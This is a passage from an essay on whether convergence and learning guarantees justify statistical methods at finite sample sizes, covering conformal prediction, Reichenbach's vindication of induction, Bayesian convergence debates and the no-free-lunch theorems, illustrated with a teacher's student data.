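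If the test doesn't reject the line, the line may be right or the sample may be too small. A rejection doesn't mean the teacher should switch to the smooth curve, because the sample may still be below the crossover size. In another example from the notes, the true relationship is very slightly bent, and the line predicts a little better until the sample reaches about 500.

### Guarantees that hold at every sample size

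Some guarantees hold without a parametric model or a large sample. Suppose a teacher picks four of eight students at random for tutoring, and all four later score higher than the other four. If tutoring had no effect, the marks would have been the same whichever four the teacher picked. Only one of the 70 possible choices would then give this result, so its probability is 1/70, or 1.4 per cent, whatever the distribution of marks. Rank tests and permutation tests work this way.

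These tests limit false alarms but don't guarantee that the teacher will detect a real effect. With two students in each group, even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six, so no result can be convincing. Larger samples help, but only pointwise. Shah and Peters note that one rank test of independence eventually detects any given relationship between two variables, but no test can detect every relationship at any single sample size.

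Another guarantee covers the whole distribution of a single measurement. In 1956, Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz bounded the probability that the shares of the sample and the population below a cut-off differ by more than ε at one or more cut-offs. Pascal Massart found the best constant in 1990, which makes the bound 2 exp(−2nε²), the same as Hoeffding's for a single proportion. With 1,000 marks, the teacher can therefore estimate the shares below all cut-offs at once to within 4.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

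If marks run from 0 to 100, the band also puts the population mean within 4.3 marks of the sample mean. But Romano and Wolf calculate that for evenly spread marks, an interval based on such a band needs nearly six times as much data as the best one. For costs with no upper limit, the band doesn't limit how high the mean could be, because up to 4.3 per cent of the population could lie any distance above the largest observation. It doesn't limit the height of the density either, because the density is the slope of the curve of shares, which can be extremely steep over a short distance without leaving the band.

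Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, puts a guaranteed margin around the predictions of any method. The teacher fits a model to part of the sample and calculates how far its predictions are from the marks of 99 other students. The 90th smallest of these 99 errors is the margin. If a new student comes from the same distribution, that student's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is within the margin with probability at least 90 per cent. This holds even if the model is bad, though the margin will then be wide. A wide margin can also mean that the marks are hard to predict by any method, and the teacher can't tell from the 99 errors which is the cause.

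The 90 per cent is an average over samples and over students. For a particular set of 99 students, the true coverage typically differs from 90 per cent by about three percentage points. Coverage can also vary between students. If one student in ten is much harder to predict than the rest, the intervals might miss the marks of all those students and contain everyone else's. In 2014 Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman showed that a method can guarantee coverage separately at each value of a continuous measurement, under every distribution, only if its intervals are infinitely long on average.

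The teacher can guarantee coverage within a few broad groups by calculating a margin for each group separately. With 99 students in ten groups, though, each group has only about ten, so its margin for 90 per cent coverage is its largest error.

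## Is convergence in the long run a reason to trust a method now?

Charles Peirce, the nineteenth-century American philosopher, thought that convergence was the only possible justification for generalising from observations. He imagined an ancient Greek who has seen the tide rise every half-day and concludes that it always will. Peirce defended this conclusion by arguing that the method, if the Greek persists in it, "must eventually correct any error that it leads us into" (quoted in Lin, 2024, *Convergence to the Truth*). This defence sets no time limit for the correction, and philosophers still disagree about whether eventual correction is a reason to use a method now.

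### Reichenbach's wager

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that we cannot justify induction, the inference from what we have observed to what we have not. Logic alone can't justify it, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. Pointing to induction's past success doesn't help either, because that assumes past success is a guide to the future.

In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an extract from his 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach accepts both points but asks for less than Hume did. In his example, it is reasonable for a doctor to operate without knowing whether the operation will save the patient, if the doctor knows that nothing else could.

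For Reichenbach, the aim of induction is to find the limit of a frequency. Suppose a teacher keeps a running record of the share of students who have passed. The share has a limit p if, for every margin ε, it eventually comes within ε of p and stays there. Reichenbach's rule, now known as the straight rule, estimates the limit as the share so far. If there is a limit, then by definition the rule's error eventually stays below any ε. No method can find a limit that doesn't exist. Reichenbach concludes that the straight rule is the best wager available.

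Unlike the consistency theorems, the argument doesn't assume that students are independent draws from one distribution. Without an assumption of this kind, the teacher can't even say that a large error after 400 students is improbable.

Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, reviews the main objections. One is that the teacher could refuse to predict, which avoids false beliefs if there is no limit. The straight rule is therefore not the best option unless the teacher has to make some prediction. A more damaging objection is that prediction might succeed even without a limit, because a soothsayer could correctly predict every student's result while the pass rate swings up and down forever.

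Reichenbach replied that the soothsayer's success rate would then have a limit, which the straight rule could find. Gerhard Schurz has developed this idea into a method called meta-induction, which weights the available prediction methods by their past success. It relies on a type of theorem from machine learning that holds for any sequence of outcomes. If ten methods each predict a probability of passing for 400 students in turn, a suitably weighted average of their predictions has an average absolute error at most 5.4 percentage points above that of the best method. This guarantee applies at a specific sample size. But if all ten methods predict badly, the weighted average may too.

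### Infinitely many rules with the same limit

Suppose that 240 of the teacher's 400 students have passed. The straight rule gives an estimate of 60 per cent. A second rule adds 1,000 imaginary students who all passed and gives 1,240/1,400, or 89 per cent. A third adds 1,000 imaginary students who all failed and gives 17 per cent. If the true share stays at 60 per cent, all three estimates are within a tenth of a percentage point of it after a million students. With a billion imaginary students instead of 1,000, the second and third rules would still converge, but after a million real students their estimates would be near 100 and 0 per cent.

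For any sample and any estimate between 0 and 100 per cent, we can construct a rule that gives this estimate now and converges to the limit later. Wesley Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, thought Reichenbach's approach was the most promising available, but objected that it justifies "too wide a variety of rules". Reichenbach knew about these other rules but preferred the straight rule because he thought it carried the smallest risk. He considered the choice relatively unimportant because all the rules lead to the same limit. But the choice matters a great deal to someone with 400 students if one rule gives an estimate of 17 per cent and another gives 89.

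In a 1963 paper, *On Vindicating Induction*, Salmon tried to exclude the rivals with two further requirements. The first is that the estimates for all possible outcomes must be non-negative and add up to one. A rule that adds 1,000 imaginary cases of whichever outcome we ask about fails this test, because it gives 89 per cent for passing and 83 per cent for failing.

The second requirement is that an estimate not depend on the language used to describe the data. Suppose a rule shares 1,000 imaginary students equally among the possible results. With two results, pass and fail, it estimates the pass rate at 53 per cent. If the teacher divides the passes into distinctions and ordinary passes, there are three results, and the estimate rises to 65 per cent, although no student's result has changed.

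The straight rule passes this test but has a different language problem, which Nelson Goodman had pointed out. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and examined before 2100, or if it is blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Applied to both words, the straight rule predicts both that emeralds first examined after 2100 will be green and that they will be blue. Salmon therefore had to restrict which words the rule applies to. In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, he later acknowledged that Reichenbach's arguments had not persuaded most other philosophers.

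Even if Salmon had succeeded completely, that would not have helped much with non-parametric methods. There is only one obvious way to calculate the share of a sample that passed, but many ways to estimate how the chance of passing changes with study hours. Nearest-neighbour averages with different rules for choosing k can all be consistent, and there is no special reason to treat any one of them as the straight rule for curves.

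### Which long run did Keynes mean?

People often object to arguments of this kind by quoting John Maynard Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead." The remark comes from *A Tract on Monetary Reform* (1923), in a discussion of the theory that doubling the amount of money doubles prices. Keynes accepted that this was probably true in the long run, but argued that people also change how much cash they hold, so prices can behave quite differently in the meantime.

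Eich points out in *Are we all dead in the long run?* that Keynes called "*this* long run" a misleading guide to current affairs. Keynes was criticising economists who relied on an eventual equilibrium without saying whether it would take twelve months or seven years, or what would happen to people before then. He was not indifferent to the future, and in 1942 he wrote that almost anything is possible in the long run.

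Read this way, the remark is a fair criticism of relying on consistency alone, which also doesn't specify how large a sample is needed for an accurate estimate. The criticism doesn't apply to limit theorems that include a rate and its constants, as some do under stronger assumptions, because the teacher can then calculate the sample size needed.

### A rule for today from a limit

Rudolf Carnap raised the same difficulty for Reichenbach in 1945, objecting that rules about the long run seem to imply nothing about what to believe now. Lin describes a reply that grew out of Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s. If convergence alone is too weak a standard, we can ask for the highest standard that some method can meet.

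Lin's example is the question of whether all ravens are black. A method takes observations of ravens one at a time and outputs "yes", "no" or "don't know". Lin assumes that if any raven is not black, one will eventually turn up. No method can guarantee the right answer after a fixed number of ravens, because the next raven might be the first that isn't black. But a method that outputs "yes" until a raven of another colour appears, and "no" from then on, is guaranteed to reach the right answer eventually and keep it. As with universal consistency, the number of observations needed depends on the truth.

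Convergence alone would allow a method to answer "no" after ten black ravens, provided that it eventually returned to "yes". Lin adds a requirement of stability, which means that once a method has the right answer, it never gives it up. The two requirements together forbid that "no":

1. If all ravens are black, the method must eventually change to "yes" in order to converge. Suppose that it does so after fifty black ravens.
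2. But the fifty-first raven might be white. The correct answer was then "no" all along.
3. In that case the method had the right answer after ten ravens and had given it up by the fiftieth, so it is not stable.

A requirement about the whole future therefore gives us a rule that applies now, but the rule doesn't require an answer at any particular time. A method that returns "don't know" for the first trillion ravens, and then follows the ordinary rule, is both convergent and stable.

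In *Means-Ends Epistemology*, Schulte (2001) asks for fast as well as steady convergence. This excludes the waiting method, because answering "yes" from the start reaches the truth at least as early whatever colour the ravens are, and earlier if they are all black. But the same argument doesn't exclude the estimator from the first section that returns zero until the sample reaches a trillion. If the true mean is zero, this estimator has no error until then, so the sample average is not at least as good in every case.

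Kevin Kelly's work in formal learning theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* traces back to Putnam and Clark Glymour, judges a method by another standard, how many times it changes its answer. Suppose we want to know how many bends a curve has, and each bend becomes unmistakable once the data are precise enough. A method that answers "one" before detecting any bends must eventually switch to "none" if no bend appears. If a bend then appears, it must change again, whereas a method that started with "none" changes only once.

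Kelly concludes that we should prefer the simplest answer compatible with the data. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) presents this norm as an alternative to Bayesianism. The norm gives the teacher a reason to start with a straight line, but only because starting there avoids unnecessary changes of mind. It doesn't imply that the line is probably true, or that it will predict next year's results well.

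When the data are random, no method can guarantee an exactly correct answer or full stability, because an unlucky run of students can always pull a good estimate away from the truth. Lin therefore relies on statistical consistency and weaker forms of stability. Konstantin Genin, for example, requires that the chance of having the right answer never drop by much as the sample grows. Pestov's classification method meets a similar standard because its expected error never rises, but that error can still be large at 400 students.

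### Bayesians who are certain of success

A Bayesian starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each hypothesis, and updates it as data arrive. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) discusses a theorem that seems to guarantee success for problems such as finding the bias of a coin. Any prior gives a total probability of zero to the hypotheses under which the updated probabilities fail to concentrate on the truth, so Bayesians are certain in advance that they will converge on it.

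The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it is relative to the prior. Someone who is certain that a coin lands heads one time in three is also certain of converging to the truth, but will do so only if that is the coin's true bias. A broader prior solves this problem when there are finitely many possible outcomes, such as heads and tails. David Freedman proved in 1963 that in this finite case the method converges to the truth exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small.

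With infinitely many possible outcomes, giving positive probability to the neighbourhood of the true distribution may not be enough for convergence. In a well-known 1986 example by Diaconis and Freedman, a laboratory repeatedly measures an unknown quantity and knows only that the errors are symmetric around zero. Its prior for the error distribution is centred on a Cauchy distribution but gives positive probability to the neighbourhood of every symmetric distribution. The probabilities for the unknown quantity then behave much as if the errors were Cauchy.

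Suppose nearly all the errors are close to +2 or −2, in equal numbers, on a scale where the Cauchy curve falls to half its height at a distance of 1. A Cauchy curve centered on the true value is two units from both clusters of measurements. The measurements are more probable if we move the curve about 1.7 units to either side, which puts it very close to one cluster and far from the other. As data accumulate, the laboratory becomes increasingly confident in one of these two wrong values, and may switch between them. The plain average of the measurements would have converged to the truth.

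Belot mainly objects that Bayesian theory requires a kind of arrogance. In one of his examples, someone sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and wants to know whether the number is a fraction, which it is if the digits eventually repeat forever. If this person is open-minded, then whatever the digits so far, some continuations would make "fraction" seem likely and others would make it seem unlikely. An opponent who chooses the digits can then keep changing the person's mind forever.

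Such sequences are also typical in a sense that Belot takes from topology. Any finite start can be continued to add another change of mind, and so extended to a sequence with endless changes. The sequences without endless changes form a negligible set. The Bayesian must nevertheless give the set of typical sequences a probability of zero.

In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot argues against philosophers who follow Reichenbach in treating guaranteed convergence as the mark of a good method. He uses problems where no method can guarantee convergence. Deciding from a number's digits whether it is a fraction is such a problem. Suppose a method converges to "yes" for every fraction. An opponent who chooses the digits can repeat a pattern until the answer is "yes", add digits that don't repeat until the answer changes, and then return to a repeating pattern. If the answer never changes during the non-repeating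 digits, the method is wrong about a number that is not a fraction. Otherwise the opponent can keep the answer changing forever, and the method never converges.

Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies that we can largely answer the charge by considering large but finite numbers of observations. The theorem then implies only that the person expects to be close to the truth with high probability once the number is large enough. The person can still seriously doubt whether any particular number is large enough, as a teacher with 400 students should.

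Adam Elga replied in 2016 that the certainty comes from an assumption called countable additivity, which some Bayesians reject. It requires the probabilities in any infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities to add up to the probability that one of them is true. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that all ravens are black and that a white one will eventually appear, and considers every position for the first white raven equally likely. Each position must then have probability zero, although together they have probability one half. However many black ravens this person sees, they rule out only possibilities of probability zero, so the probability that all ravens are black stays at one half. This person therefore knows in advance that there is a 50 per cent chance of never converging. The example shows that humility is possible without countable additivity, but here it comes from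 a prior that no number of black ravens can change.

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues object to Belot's topological standard itself in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018). They show that it requires extreme beliefs about how observed frequencies behave in the limit. After any finite number of results, a long enough run of passes would raise the pass rate above 99 per cent, and a longer run of fails would then bring it below 1 per cent. Sequences whose pass rate swings between these extremes forever are therefore typical in the topological sense. A teacher who adjusted a prior to match this sense of typical would be practically certain that the pass rate never settles down, which is not a modest belief. I think this is a good reason not to treat typical sequences as probable ones, though it is still odd to be certain of success on every such problem.

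### Is inconsistency at least a fault?

Lin reports that frequentist statisticians generally regard consistency as a minimum qualification for a method. The argument is that if a method would still give the wrong answer with unlimited data, we can't blame the error on a shortage of data. On this view, inconsistency is a serious fault, but being consistent is only a weak point in a method's favor.

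An estimator that uses the sample average until the sample reaches a trillion observations and returns zero afterwards is inconsistent, but it matches the sample average for every sample anyone will ever collect. An estimator that returns zero until that point and the sample average afterwards is consistent but useless. Requiring consistency as a minimum standard would rule out the first and allow the second, so it is not a good guide to choosing an estimator for 400 students.

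Nobody would propose either estimator, but a similar case arises with ordinary methods. With the constants used earlier for the crossover, a linear model in ten measurements is more accurate than the non-parametric method until there are about 470 million students. For a teacher who will never have more than a few thousand, the linear model is always more accurate, even though it is inconsistent.

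The teacher can make the method consistent by planning to switch to a nearest-neighbour method at a billion students, but the predictions for every student the teacher will ever meet stay the same. If consistency were necessary for a prediction to be justified, a plan for students who will never exist could turn an unjustified prediction into a justified one. This is hard to accept, and it counts against Lin's thesis that a justified method must achieve the highest mode of convergence available. Lin could answer that the thesis evaluates whole methods, as Peirce did when he wrote of persisting in one. It is reasonable to evaluate whole methods, but the teacher wants to know about this year's predictions.

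Inconsistency is still a useful warning when the permanent error is large compared with the chance error in the sample at hand. Suppose an estimate has a permanent bias b and a standard error s, and the teacher uses the usual 95 per cent confidence interval. If b is a tenth of s, the interval still contains the true value about 95 per cent of the time. This falls to 83 per cent if b equals s, and to 48 per cent if b is twice s. Since s shrinks as the sample grows, a bias that hardly affects the interval with 100 students can make it miss the true value much more often with 10,000.

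The reason for an inconsistency can also matter more than the inconsistency itself. The greedy decision tree described earlier fails on a checkerboard because no single cut improves the fit. This can happen with a few hundred observations, so it is a practical problem, unlike an inconsistency that shows up only after a trillion.

### Assumptions the teacher is prepared to state

David Wolpert's "no-free-lunch" theorems from the 1990s seem to show that no learning method is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with oatmeal that may or may not be tasty on each of three days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting each day's oatmeal from the days before. Every rule gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three histories,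 and no days right in one history. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is right half the time on average.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to giving the histories equal weight. This amounts to assuming that each day is an independent coin toss, so that yesterday's oatmeal contains no information about today's. Unsurprisingly, no rule can learn under that assumption, and Wolpert gives no good reason to accept it. They replace the theorem with the weaker claim that every method using only data does badly in some situation where another such method does well.

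They answer the remaining problem by saying that many standard methods take a model as input along with the data, and the user has to choose the model. A teacher might choose as the model the 21 cut-offs at whole hours from 0 to 20, and let the method pick the one that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample of n students. The expected error rate is then at most √(log 21/(2n)) above that of the best of the 21, using the natural logarithm. With 400 students this bound is 6.2 percentage points, whatever the distribution of students. For a model with a billion classifiers, the bound is 16 points.

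Picking the cut-off with the most mistakes instead gives an expected error rate within 6.2 points of the worst of the 21. Wolpert argued that the no-free-lunch theorems leave us with no more reason to use cross-validation than its opposite, which picks the method that did worst on held-out data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald can reply that, for a given set of candidates, cross-validation is guaranteed to come close to the best and its opposite to the worst. These guarantees still require students to be independent draws from the same distribution.

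This justification is relative to a model. If the teacher has reason to believe that some cut-off predicts well, the bound gives a reason to trust the one the method picks. But the method will predict badly if every cut-off does. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly concludes that learning theory justifies a preference for simple models only relative to the model chosen.

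The approach is harder to apply to nearest neighbours, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald think may be better viewed as a method that uses only data. The method has a built-in assumption that students with similar hours have similar chances of passing, but the teacher can still make this assumption explicit. Suppose 400 students are spread evenly from 0 to 20 hours, and the teacher is willing to assume that an extra hour never changes the chance of passing by more than 20 percentage points. To estimate the chance at eight hours, the teacher can average the results of the 28 students within 0.7 hours of that. The bias is then at most 7 points and the standard deviation at most 9.4, so the typical error is at most about 12 points.

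If the teacher assumes a limit of 5 points per hour, a wider window with 68 students brings the typical error down to at most about 7 points. This bound depends on the assumed limit, which other people can examine and reject. Universal consistency alone gives no such bound for any sample size.

The assumption behind a large neural network is often unclear. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that deep learning doesn't separate cleanly into a general method and a model chosen by the user. A teacher who uses such a network may have good evidence from held-out students that it works, but be unable to say what has to be true of students for it to keep working.

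The teacher also needs a reason to believe the limit of 5 points per hour, and that reason probably comes from experience with earlier students, which is another induction with its own assumptions. Elliott Sober has argued that Hume confused two claims. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that there is one assumption, such as the uniformity of nature, that every induction needs. The two claims differ in the order of "every" and "some", as pointwise and uniform guarantees do. The teacher can therefore defend a claim about study hours without defending one about the whole universe. But that claim still needs support, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that asking for further reasons eventually leads out of machine learning and into Hume's original problem, which their argument does not solve.
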